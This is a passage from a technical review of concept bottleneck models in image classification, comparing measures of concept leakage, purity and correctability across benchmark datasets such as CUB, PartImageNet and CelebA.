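| CUB, LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| CUB, label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Many of the concept AUCs are below 0.5, the score for random guessing, and the paper doesn't explain why. The comparison with the expert-trained model is safer to rely on than the absolute numbers.

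On Shapes3D, the label-free model found the red pill almost as well as the expert-trained model, but its concepts were far worse and leaked heavily. Its value for "green object" also carried information about green and lime walls and floors. LaBo leaked even more. VLG-CBM had a leakage of only 0.06, but Debole and colleagues warn that a model that performs poorly on the task will automatically score low on this measure, and VLG-CBM performed poorly here.

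On CelebA, every machine-labelled model predicted gender at least as well as the expert-trained one, but their concepts were less accurate and more entangled. Their leakage ranged from 0.42 for LaBo to 0.99 for the model trained on LLaVA's answers. In the LLaVA-trained model, the value for "wearing lipstick" also predicted arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces. All four attributes are probably not equally common among the men and women in the dataset, so the value may have become an estimate of gender. The expert-trained model also leaked, with a score of 0.41.

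A model can have low leakage and still get its concepts wrong. On the bird data, the label-free model had a leakage of 0.01 but a concept AUC of only 0.25. The leakage measure detects only concept values that predict the answer better than the true concepts do, and wrong values don't always do that. VLG-CBM had much better bird concepts than the other machine-labelled models, as expected from its better labels.

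### Why accurate answers hid wrong concepts

The label predictor uses only the concept values, not their names. If someone shuffled the names of the 112 bird concepts after training, every predicted class would stay the same, but nearly every explanation would become false. Task accuracy therefore measures how well the values separate the classes, which they can do without matching their names.

A pretrained network's features can already contain the information needed to classify an image, whether or not the concept names fit. Wang and Paschke used random phrases to show that enough CLIP scores preserve most of what CLIP detects in an image, whatever the phrases are. On CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues and Debole and colleagues both used backbones that had already learned to recognise the 200 bird species, so the label-free model's features could separate the species before it had any concepts.

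Long concept lists help too. The original LaBo used thousands of sentences for the birds, but its F1 score was only 0.27 with the 112 expert concepts. Debole and colleagues blame the lack of a backbone trained on birds, and also suggest that longer lists pass more information to the classifier. In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues identified 75.8% of the birds from CLIP's scores for 312 expert concepts without a bird-trained backbone, which fits the second explanation better.

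Some phrases on the generated lists can't describe a photograph. The label-free model's list for birds includes "a loud, harsh cry", and VLG-CBM's includes "a trackpad or mouse". CLIP still gives such a phrase a different score for each image, and a label predictor can use those differences.

The pretrained models in these tests are old or small by current standards. Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of the cost, and acknowledge that better models might label more accurately. More accurate labels would not, however, remove the leakage in the models trained on expert labels.

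### Correcting CLIP with some human labels

When Selvaraj and colleagues examined CLIP's mistakes, they found that it tends to assign a bird's main colour to every part of its body. For an orange bird with black wings, CLIP's highest-scoring concepts included an orange bill, throat, upper tail and wing.

Their remedy keeps CLIP's scores and adds a learned correction:

concept scores = CLIP scores + W × image features

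The method adds the matrix W and leaves CLIP unchanged. Training combines three losses. A concept loss compares the scores with the true concepts, but only for images that have concept labels. A contrastive loss based on class labels, as in BotCL, extends the effect of the concept labels to images without them. The third loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, before and after | Task accuracy, before and after | Share of concept labels used |
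|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 24.4%, 63.5% | 75.8%, 81.5% | 30% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 58.9%, 77.5% | 95.6%, 98.5% | 0.1% |
| AwA2 | 49.0%, 81.1% | 90.1%, 93.2% | 1.4% |

Concept accuracy rose by 29.95 percentage points on average. The bird figures must come from a stricter measure than the one Koh and colleagues used, because a model that always answered "absent" would score far above 24% on theirs.

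The saving in labels was large on two datasets but modest on CUB, where the method used nine labelled images per species. Like BotCL, the contrastive loss also tends to give every image of a class the same concepts. After training, the highest-scoring concepts for a photograph of a chimpanzee included "smelly" and "fast". Neither is visible, so the model must have recognised the chimpanzee and reproduced its usual labels. Some of the gain in concept accuracy probably comes from recognising the class in this way.

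A test on white blood cells avoids part of the problem because the researchers evaluated only the cell attributes, with no classification task. They started from a version of CLIP for pathology and raised its accuracy from 42.6% to 64.2% using half of the attribute labels. A network that predicted the attributes directly reached 66.1%.

### Testing concepts that have no true labels

Neither comparison is possible for a model that discovers its own concepts, because no one has labeled where those concepts occur. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that work without such labels.

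They compared five models. DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM use sparse autoencoders. SALF-CBM uses CLIP to score phrases at different places in an image, and DCBM groups similar image segments into concepts. CFM stands for "Concept Foundation Model" and is unrelated to Wang and Paschke's concept flow models.

MSAE and CFM use a variant called a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the image description from nested groups of concepts. MSAE, for example, uses groups of 64, 128 and 256. This encourages the model to learn both broad and detailed concepts.

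The first measure, semantic coherence, tests whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image, Alshami and colleagues map the regions that activated the concept and encode them as vectors with DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. The score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, and 1 would mean that they all match.

They also used two measures of mixed meaning, both based on the 15 images where a concept is strongest. For the Concept Polysemantic Entropy score (CPE), a vision-language model describes the highlighted regions in short phrases, and the score rises with the variety of the phrases. The Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS), which the researchers introduced, sorts the DINOv2 descriptions into two to six clusters. It gives the share of concepts whose regions fall into clearly separate clusters. The table shows results for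 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset:

| Model | Semantic coherence | Concepts with mixed meaning (VPS) |
|---|---|---|
| MSAE | 0.349 | 39.5% |
| CFM | 0.267 | 33.1% |
| DCBM | 0.194 | 38.1% |
| DN-CBM | 0.185 | 61.7% |
| SALF-CBM | 0.160 | 65.2% |

Coherence was weak for every model on this dataset and the three others, and it was weakest where the relevant parts of the image are small. The two Matryoshka models did best, but even MSAE's concepts ranged from completely incoherent to highly coherent.

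CPE ranks the models in nearly the opposite order to VPS. CFM and MSAE are among the models with the most mixed concepts under CPE and the least mixed under VPS. Alshami and colleagues trust VPS more, because earlier user studies and their own example images suggest that these two models' concepts usually have one meaning. They argue that verbal descriptions can miss fine visual details or fit things that look different. CPE also depends on where one draws the edge of a highlighted region.

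The case for VPS is reasonable but not settled. In a study where 45 people judged 60 concepts, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with VPS (p = 0.023) and 0.18 with CPE (p = 0.002). The stronger correlation has the larger reported p-value, which can't happen if both calculations used the same number of concepts or ratings. The researchers say that the p-values don't establish a difference between the two measures. Some of them also helped develop CFM and DN-CBM, whose user studies they cite against CPE. When they replaced DINOv2 with two other networks, the Matryoshka models still had the fewest mixed concepts at low thresholds for separating clusters, but some rankings changed at higher thresholds.

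Concepts can be hard to use even when each has a single meaning. DN-CBM had about 615 active concepts for each bird photograph and CFM about 95, far more than a person would check. Neither CPE nor VPS compares a concept with its name, so a concept that responds only to suspension bridges would get a perfect score even if it were named "lisbon".

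## How leakage and purity are measured, and what the measures show

Researchers need to measure how much surplus information a model holds before they can settle whether it does harm. Accuracy is little help in measuring this. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two soft models on rendered 3D scenes, weighting the concept labels ten times as heavily in one as in the other. Both models reached 100% accuracy on concepts and on the task, but one leaked far more than the other.

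They show how this can happen in a smaller experiment. The model learns two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is "yes" if at least one is present. In a hard model, most predictions for the first concept lie near 0 or 1. In a soft model with λ = 1, they form additional clusters that depend on the answer and on the other concept, although rounding them at 0.5 gives almost the same concept accuracy. With λ = 0.01, the predictions follow the answer more closely than they follow the concept.

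### Scores for the two kinds of leakage

Parisini and colleagues define one score for each kind of leakage. The concept-task leakage score (CTL) compares what the predicted value ĉ_i and the true label c_i reveal about the answer:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; Y) − I(c_i; Y)] / H(Y))

Dividing by the entropy of the answer keeps the score between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as zero, because a value that carries less information about the answer than its label does is a sign of poor concept learning, not of leakage. Moreau and colleagues' leakage loss squares the same difference instead.

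In the four-species example, the answer has an entropy of 2 bits, and the true label "black wing" supplies 1 of them. Suppose the soft value is 0.9 and 0.6 for the two black-winged species, and 0.4 and 0.1 for the other two. The value then identifies the species and supplies both bits, so the score is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) compares what two predicted values share with what their labels share:

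ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

In the example, the labels "black wing" and "hooked beak" share no information, so the second term is zero. If the model outputs a correct yes or no for "hooked beak", its four-valued output for "black wing" shares 1 bit with that output. The two outputs have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, so the score is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A single surplus bit thus raises both scores. The ICL is the same for both concepts, so it doesn't show which one has the surplus bit.

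A model's two overall scores are averages over its concepts. Parisini and colleagues call one model leakier than another only if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, they call neither model leakier.

### Estimating mutual information from examples

These formulas assume that one knows the true distributions, but researchers have only a finite set of examples. Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour method. For each example, it finds the distance to the third-nearest example, comparing both variables at once. It then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable alone, n_x and n_y. With N examples, the estimate is roughly

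I ≈ ln 3 + ln N − average of (ln n_x + ln n_y)

in units of 1.44 bits. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of two unrelated variables. A square that holds three of them covers about 5.5% of the range on each side, so both counts are about 55 and the estimate is about 0. If one variable is a copy of the other, both counts fall to about 3 and the estimate rises to 8.4 bits.

With 10,000 examples, the estimate for the copy would be 11.7 bits, and it keeps growing with more data because a continuous value contains unlimited information about itself. This is a bigger problem for the ICL, which divides by the entropy of the predicted values, than for the CTL, which divides only by the entropy of the categorical answer. For continuous values, the usual substitute for entropy depends on their scale and can be negative.

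The method was designed for continuous variables, so it is less suited to yes-or-no labels. Parisini and colleagues tested it with such labels on hard models, which they regard as free of leakage by construction. Neither score differed significantly from zero on any dataset.

Estimates also become biased as the number of dimensions grows. A concept embedding model represents each concept by 16 numbers, so if the estimate for a single label were subtracted from the estimate for these numbers, the difference would include bias as well as leakage. Parisini and colleagues therefore don't compute the CTL or ICL for such vectors. They report how much the vectors reveal without subtracting what the labels reveal.

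Noisy labels can make a good model look leaky. Suppose annotators record "black wing" wrongly for 10% of the birds in the four-species example. The labels then supply only 0.53 bits about the species. A model that detects black wings perfectly supplies 1 bit, so its CTL is 0.23 even though it encodes nothing beyond the named concept. With CUB's per-image labels, an encoder that averages out the crowdworkers' mistakes could wrongly be measured as leaky in the same way.

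### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to look for causes of leakage in three artificial datasets, CUB, and HAM10K, a collection of skin lesion photographs with 18 concepts. Leakage fell as they raised the weight λ on the concept labels, but levelled off above zero. When λ was 10 or more, training sometimes failed. On the toy data, only three of five training runs reached 90% task accuracy, and on the 3D scenes, leakage in soft models rose again.

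Models that passed on concept values as logits leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, and raising λ helped them less. A logit can take any value, which leaves more room for information that a yes-or-no label doesn't contain.

Missing concepts had a more consistent effect. The researchers first trained label predictors on the true labels, with and without some of the concepts:

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy, all true labels | Accuracy, reduced set |
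|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| Shapes3D | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| CUB | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

They then trained soft models on both sets at three levels of λ. The models with missing concepts leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training rewards the model for encoding that information in the value for the grade.

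A label predictor that is too simple has a similar effect. When the label was a nonlinear function of the concepts and the label predictor was linear, leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons, and strong concept supervision usually didn't offset the increase. A developer who picks a linear predictor because it is easy to interpret may therefore get less trustworthy concepts.

Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concepts before building the model. If even the most flexible predictor does badly and nobody can supply more labels, they conclude that the dataset isn't suitable for a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga would use a leaky model in that case.

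### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models leaked information about the answer in every setting tried, and their vectors clustered by class. Models whose vectors contained more information about the answer had higher task accuracy, but concept accuracy was unrelated to task accuracy. The information about the answer must come through the vectors, because task accuracy on CUB stayed almost the same when 90% of the model's concepts were removed.

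Raising λ, or correcting concepts more often during training, reduced leakage in the concept probabilities shown to users. But over the same range, each concept's vector contained more information about the other concepts. A leakage score computed from the probabilities would therefore improve even as the label predictor received more surplus information. Part of this increase may be harmless, because a vector that captures its own concept better also contains more information about any correlated concept, and the vector measure doesn't subtract this.

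On the toy data and CUB, Parisini and colleagues also found what they call alignment leakage. Each concept has two vectors, and the one that matches the true label carried more information about the answer than the other. Training with corrections encourages this, since a correction always selects the matching vector. The effect didn't appear on the other three datasets.

These findings show that the vectors carry a lot of information, as the designers of concept embedding models intended. They don't show how much of it is surplus, because the measure has no baseline from the true labels.

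### Measuring everything the true concepts leave out

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure all the concepts together. Their leakage is the information that the predicted values add about the answer once all the true labels are known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

They estimate the two terms with two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that also receives the predicted values. They estimate each entropy as the classifier's average −log p for the right answer on held-out examples. This works only if each classifier's confidence matches how often it is right, so they first divide its scores by a number fitted to make the two match.

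To test the measure, Makonnen and colleagues generated data in which some features determine the concepts, while others leak into the predicted values and also affect the answer. The estimates generally fell as the researchers moved features from the leak into the true concepts. Boosted decision trees gave the steadiest results, while a small neural network became erratic in noisy data. Some of the smallest settings produced negative estimates, although true information can't be negative. The experiments confirm that the measure moves in the right direction, but they don't establish that its size is right, because both classifiers are imperfect and the difference between them can be too high or too low.

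This measure can detect information that several concepts hold only in combination, which the CTL misses because it examines one concept at a time. But it cannot detect leakage when the concept set is complete, meaning that the true labels determine the answer. H(Y | C) is then zero, so the measured leakage is also zero, whatever the predicted values contain. In CUB, each species has a unique set of species-level labels, so even a concept layer that encoded the whole photograph would have no leakage by this definition.

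The older test, which counts accuracy above what the true concepts allow, has the same weakness, and has it for incomplete concept sets too. With perfect labels, the 22 CUB concepts in the table above allow 83.6% accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model identified 73.3% of the birds with 22 concepts, compared with 47.6% for an independent model. If those are the same 22 concepts, the hybrid model would pass the test because its accuracy is below 83.6%.

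### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced two scores in 2023 that measure how far concepts mix with one another. For the Oracle Impurity Score, they train a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the true label of concept j from the learned value of concept i. They arrange the resulting AUCs in a matrix and compare it with the matrix obtained from the true labels:

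OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences)

In Mahinpei and colleagues' toy model with all three concepts labelled, each unit predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for unrelated labels. Six of the nine entries therefore differ by about 0.15, which gives a score of about 0.24.

Parisini and colleagues found that this score is clearly above zero even for hard models, and about as high as for some models that leak heavily. It also varies between repeated measurements of the same model, because each measurement trains new networks (12,432 for CUB's 112 concepts). Squaring the differences may explain part of the problem, because it prevents random errors from canceling out and a concept that the model predicts badly raises the score just as a leaking one does.

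The Niche Impurity Score measures whether a group of concept values reveals a concept that none of them should represent. Parisini and colleagues found that this score was also high for hard models, and that it was lower for models that leaked more. They were comparing these scores with their own, partly by how well each one tracked the success of corrections. But a leakage score that is high for hard models has a problem whichever criterion is used.

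### Retraining on shuffled labels

The shuffled-label test avoids estimating mutual information. It shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the model. In the four-species example, half the birds of every species would then be labeled as having a black wing. A concept value that carried only information about its concept label would be near 0.5 for every photograph, so the label predictor could exceed the 25% accuracy of guessing only through leakage.

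The result describes the design more than a particular model, because it measures how much information can pass through the bottleneck when the labels are useless. Staying at chance on shuffled labels is a demanding test, and a design that fails it may still leak little in practice, since a model trained on real labels may use less of that capacity.

### Hard and soft concepts compared

Alshami and colleagues applied the CTL and a purity score of their own to six kinds of model trained on concept labels. Besides CUB, they used two datasets whose concepts are parts of objects. PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, such as "quadruped head" and "bird wing". Their version of Pascal-Part has 20 classes and 89 concepts. The table gives task accuracy, averaged over three training runs:

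| Model | Concepts | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Hard | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| Stochastic, covariance per image | Hard | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| Stochastic, shared covariance | Hard | 73% | 10% | 52% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | Soft | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Concept embedding | Soft | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Minimal | Soft | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| Ordinary network | None | 73% | 77% | 89% |

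The hard models had almost no leakage by the CTL on any dataset, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports none for its own binary concepts. The soft models leaked more, especially on the two part datasets. On PartImageNet, all six models predicted the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy, so missed parts don't explain why the hard models failed. A label predictor trained on the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy, because knowing that an animal has a quadruped's head and body doesn't identify its species.

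The soft models exceed that 12% figure by at least 59 percentage points, which is the clearest measurement of leakage in this literature. It doesn't require estimating mutual information, and no plausible error in the 12% could account for the gap. The minimal model is supposed to remove surplus information, but at the setting Alshami and colleagues used, it leaked about as much as the others. Its results on CUB may also reflect a training problem, because its concept accuracy was 72%, far below the 96% that Almudévar and colleagues reported for a smaller set of CUB concepts.

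Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits leakage in soft models. The PartImageNet results are strong evidence against this, since the joint model predicted 99% of the concepts correctly and still identified 71% of the classes. Their better evidence is that leakage on PartImageNet fell steadily when they raised the weight on the concept labels from 0.001 to 1, though it hardly changed on CUB.

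Hard models have low CTL on CUB partly because the species fixes each species-level label. The label therefore already gives as much information about the species as any yes-or-no value that is "yes" equally often can, and a reasonably accurate hard concept can barely exceed that amount. On PartImageNet, however, the hard models stayed just below the 12% limit, which independently supports the low score.

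Soft concepts improved task accuracy little or not at all on CUB, where the concepts determine the species, but by more than 60 points on PartImageNet, where they don't. This is the pattern we would expect from Espinosa Zarlenga's argument about missing concepts. Missing concepts can't be the whole explanation on Pascal-Part, because the two stochastic models had the same concept accuracy but differed by 18 points in task accuracy. Alshami and colleagues say hard models can be difficult to train.

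### A purity score and its baseline

Alshami and colleagues' purity score tests whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than it matches any other. They measure the distance between a true concept and a predicted one by what each leaves unknown about the other:

distance = H(C_i | Ĉ_j) + H(Ĉ_j | C_i), and agreement = 1 / (1 + distance)

Purity is the gap between the best and second-best agreement, averaged over the true concepts. Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets.

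Even a perfect model scores below 1 on this measure. If two unrelated concepts are each present half the time, each concept has a distance of 0 and an agreement of 1 with its own prediction, and a distance of 2 bits and an agreement of 1/3 with the other concept's prediction, so the purity is 0.67. If both concepts are present only 10% of the time, the purity falls to 0.48. If they always occur together, as a quadruped's head and body nearly do, perfect predictions have a purity close to zero. The lower scores on the part datasets are therefore weak evidence about the models, and Alshami and colleagues also attribute them to the data. Soft values may also score lower, because any variation in them, even noise, increases H(Ĉ_j | C_i).

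A deletion test in the same benchmark shows more clearly how widely information about the class is spread across the concepts. Alshami and colleagues removed concepts one by one, starting with the most influential for each class, and averaged the remaining accuracy. On CUB, the concept embedding model kept an average of 47%, while no other model kept more than 12%. Its remaining vectors still held enough information to identify many of the birds, which agrees with Parisini and colleagues' findings.

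### What a low score leaves open

The measures can give completely different results for the same model. The next table shows their values for four versions of the four-species example, assuming perfect estimates. In the two leaky versions, the value for "black wing" identifies the species. One of these versions has no "hooked beak" concept, while the other includes it and gets it right. In the last version, both concepts are hard and accurate, but their names are swapped.

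| Measure | Faithful | Leaky, beak missing | Leaky, beak present | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-task leakage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Inter-concept leakage | 0 | – | 0.71 | 0 |
| Information beyond all true concepts | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Accuracy above true concepts | 0 points | 50 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Oracle impurity | 0 | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| Purity | 0.67 | – | 0.33 | 0.67 |

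When the concept names are swapped, every leakage measure is zero, and purity is as high as for the faithful model because purity uses the best match regardless of its name. Of the measures compared, only the Oracle Impurity Score detects the swap. Plain concept accuracy would also detect it, since it falls to 50%. Debole and colleagues' label-free bird model is a real example of low leakage with poor concepts.

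Averaging across concepts can also hide leakage. If PartImageNet's 158 classes were equally common, identifying the class would take 7.3 bits. Forty concepts with a surplus of 0.2 bits each would have an average CTL of 0.03, but together they could hold 8 bits, more than enough to identify the class.

A low score is also no evidence that the model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* tests this on invented images of robots, where the researchers know the rule behind the answers. They built their own data partly because 72 of the 123 papers on concept models that they surveyed used CUB, whose labels are noisy and partly missing. The two types of robot differ in features such as the shape of the head, mouth and feet. The relevant difference in the feet is whether they are pointy or flat, but the concept set lists only six of the ten foot designs. For the 40% of test robots with one of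 the other four designs, every foot concept is "no".

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% |

The leakage figures come from a single training run and the accuracies from ten. The probabilistic model represents each concept as a random vector, while the energy-based model learns how well images, concepts and answers fit together. The energy-based model has by far the lowest leakage. But until a user corrects something, it predicts the answer from its encoding of the image rather than from its concepts, which is why its concept values contain almost no extra information. An ordinary classifier with a separate concept detector could score just as well. A leakage score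 is informative only if the model predicts the answer from its concept values alone.

High scores also need checking, because the label predictor may not use the extra information. A simple classifier trained on robots with the four unlisted designs recovered the missing foot shape from the concept embedding model's vectors with about 99% accuracy. When the classifier was trained on the listed designs instead, its accuracy was between 30% and 90%, depending on the training run. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that a label predictor trained only on the listed designs could hardly use.

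A more direct test is to replace a model's concept values with its own yes-or-no predictions, which removes any finer information. The researchers did this for the robots whose predictions were most sensitive to the concepts. The standard model's accuracy didn't change, so it made no use of the finer differences that contributed to its leakage score of 0.052. The concept embedding model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Some of that drop may not be due to leakage, because rounding a probability of 0.55 up to 1 also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concept.

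## Whether corrections still work when concepts leak

Researchers also disagree about whether leakage makes a model harder to correct. Koh and colleagues ran the first experiments with corrections a year before the papers on leakage appeared. They simulated the user with an oracle, a program that looks up the true value of any concept. On the knee x-rays, they used separate validation data to measure how much correcting each concept alone improved the predicted grade, and then corrected the most useful concepts first. Correcting the top two lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

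The independent model gained the most from corrections. It started slightly behind the other two and did best once all ten concepts were correct. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply. The other two label predictors were trained on the encoder's predictions, which are distributed differently. When the encoder is uncertain, for example, it predicts grades close to the average, so the label predictor is rarely trained on the extreme grades that a radiologist might enter. A correction can therefore lead to a wrong label even without leakage.

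In a joint model with a concept weight of only λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly raised the error. The predicted values in that model matched their labels less well.

Leakage can't explain another result from Koh and colleagues. When they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, corrections helped less, even in the independent model, whose label predictor was never trained on predicted values. They left the cause open. The grade may not be a linear function of the concepts, in which case a linear predictor couldn't make full use of even perfect values.

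### Why a logit is awkward to correct

On the bird photographs, corrections improved the independent and sequential models, although a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. The joint model didn't improve. Koh and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they entered corrections by setting the logit of a present concept to its 95th percentile in training. The version that used probabilities did respond better.

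The meaning of the 95th percentile depends on how common the concept is. Suppose the encoder scores every photograph that shows the concept above every photograph that doesn't. If 10% of the photographs show the concept, the 95th percentile is in the middle of their scores. If only 5% do, as when ten of the 200 species share the concept, it is at the bottom of their scores, so a user who confirms the concept gives the model a value typical of a doubtful case.

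The chosen logit can also match a code for a particular species. For example, confirming that a crow's wing was black made the earlier model predict a raven. Espinosa Zarlenga later used fixed logits of +5 and −5, which correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. These values don't depend on how common a concept is, but they can still match a species' code.

### Evidence that leakage spoils corrections

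Havasi and colleagues corrected groups of concepts in their hospital and bird models. The hard models and the soft independent model improved, and the autoregressive model did best on both tasks. The soft sequential and joint models quickly got worse, and still made mistakes when given the true value of every concept.

The hospital result is more telling because the warning score there is calculated by simply adding up the concepts. A label predictor that used the concepts as named would make no mistakes once all 22 were correct. Havasi and colleagues explain that setting a soft value to 0 or 1 erases the extra information the label predictor relied on. But these label predictors were also trained on few exact zeros and ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of leakage from that of the mismatch Koh and colleagues described.

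Parisini and colleagues come closer to separating them. They train a label predictor of the same kind on the true concepts and subtract from its accuracy the accuracy of the model after all its concepts have been corrected. The difference, here called the shortfall, leaves out errors that come from missing concepts or from too simple a label predictor. They then compare pairs of models that look equally good by the usual measures:

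| Data and model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data, soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Toy data, logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| dSprites, logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites, logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3D scenes, soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D scenes, soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

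Both models of the 3D scenes get every concept and every answer right, so a user could only confirm what the models already predict. Yet confirming all the concepts of the leakier model would reduce its accuracy from 100% to about 33%. Unfamiliar values probably don't explain this drop on their own, since the other model also learned from soft values and lost no accuracy.

Parisini and colleagues then trained soft and logit models on eight versions of their datasets. The task leakage score correlated with the shortfall on all eight, with correlations from 0.49 on the skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D scenes, and 0.72 on CUB. Task leakage accounts for about 25% to 70% of the variation in the shortfall. The inter-concept score had correlations of 0.41 to 0.86, but only five of the eight were statistically significant. The models differed in λ, which affects both leakage and how close the concept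 values come to 0 and 1, so some of the correlation may reflect unfamiliar values rather than leakage.

The link between leakage and shortfall does not hold in concept embedding models, some of which leaked heavily but had no shortfall after corrections. Parisini and colleagues suggest that alignment leakage may be the reason. Setting a concept correctly selects the vector with more information about the answer, so the answer improves even if the label predictor has learned little about what the concept implies. A good response to corrections is therefore weak evidence that such a model reasons with its concepts.

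### Corrections that leave the extra information in place

A correction erases the leaked information in a soft model, but much of it remains in a concept embedding model or a hybrid. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the designs on CUB with 22 concepts in seven groups. Corrections helped concept embedding models, probabilistic models and hybrids with few extra units about as much as they helped the independent model, or more. They didn't improve joint logit models, hybrids with 500 extra units, or concept embedding models trained without random corrections.

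Leaky models thus appear in both groups. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a leaky model responds to corrections if they don't destroy the leaked information and if training includes corrected concepts. The paper tests the second condition by adding the loss described earlier, which penalises wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. With this loss, all the models that had failed became correctable.

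The main example is the 500-unit hybrid, which identified 73.3% of the birds before any corrections, against 47.6% for the independent model. The two models gave their largest weights to nearly the same concepts, whether the comparison used the top five weights or a longer or shorter list. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts correct, so it was still using information from outside the concepts. The ordinary network that Espinosa Zarlenga trained with this loss also became correctable.

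Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid is also more correctable than the independent model, because the area under its curve of accuracy against corrections is larger. But this area also depends on accuracy before any corrections. Suppose one model's accuracy rises steadily from 73% to 88% with corrections, and another's from 48% to 84%. The first averages 80.5% and the second 66%, although the second gained more than twice as much from its corrections. The area shows which model is more useful to someone who makes corrections, but not which one depends more on its concepts.

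An older result from the other side of the debate supports the defence of leakage. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might also carry the concepts, so correcting a concept would have little effect. Havasi and colleagues tested this with hard models that had a side channel and only some of the concepts. On the hospital records, corrections worked exactly as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On the birds, they were less effective only with one or two groups of concepts.

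This is because, during training, their label predictor receives the true concepts together with the side channel and learns to predict the label from both. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss does nearly the same thing. So researchers who regard leakage as a flaw and one who defends it have made side channels compatible with corrections in much the same way.

The loss can't fix a model whose corrections remove information it needs, such as the joint soft models that became less accurate when their concepts were corrected on the animal photographs.

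### Leakage poisoning

The results so far come from test images that resemble the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested corrections on images that don't. They added "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and then corrected concepts in random order. Their practical example is a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Noise in 5% of the pixels cut a concept embedding model's accuracy on the birds from 74% to 24% when it had a quarter of the concepts, which left many errors for a user to correct.

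When every concept was corrected, an ordinary soft bottleneck was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because the corrections replaced the label predictor's entire input. A concept embedding model was still much less accurate on the noisy ones, a problem Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. In the earlier lizard example, the vector for "legs" had one number for the legs and another for the skin, which was 1.5 for scales and 0 for smooth skin. Noise might change the second number to −4, a value the label predictor never received in training. Correcting "legs" repairs the first number but leaves the −4 in place.

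They propose a minimum standard for such cases: after a user supplies some concepts, the model should be right at least as often as the best classifier that knows only those concepts. In the example with four animals, if a user says that the animal in the photograph has legs, the model should be right at least half the time, however bad the photograph is.

Their remedy, MixCEM, usually meets this standard, and it was the only design tested that did so while staying accurate with missing concepts. It relies less on image-specific information when its concept predictions are uncertain, as they tend to be on noisy images. Training also deletes some of the image-specific vectors at random, so that the label predictor learns to work without them. At test time, the model averages its predictions over 50 such random deletions.

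On clean images, MixCEM's accuracy was within about two points of a concept embedding model's. On noisy animal photographs, with corrections and a tenth of the concepts, it did better by up to about 48%. It also did better on blurred and low-resolution images. It fell below the standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the researchers blame noisy concept labels.

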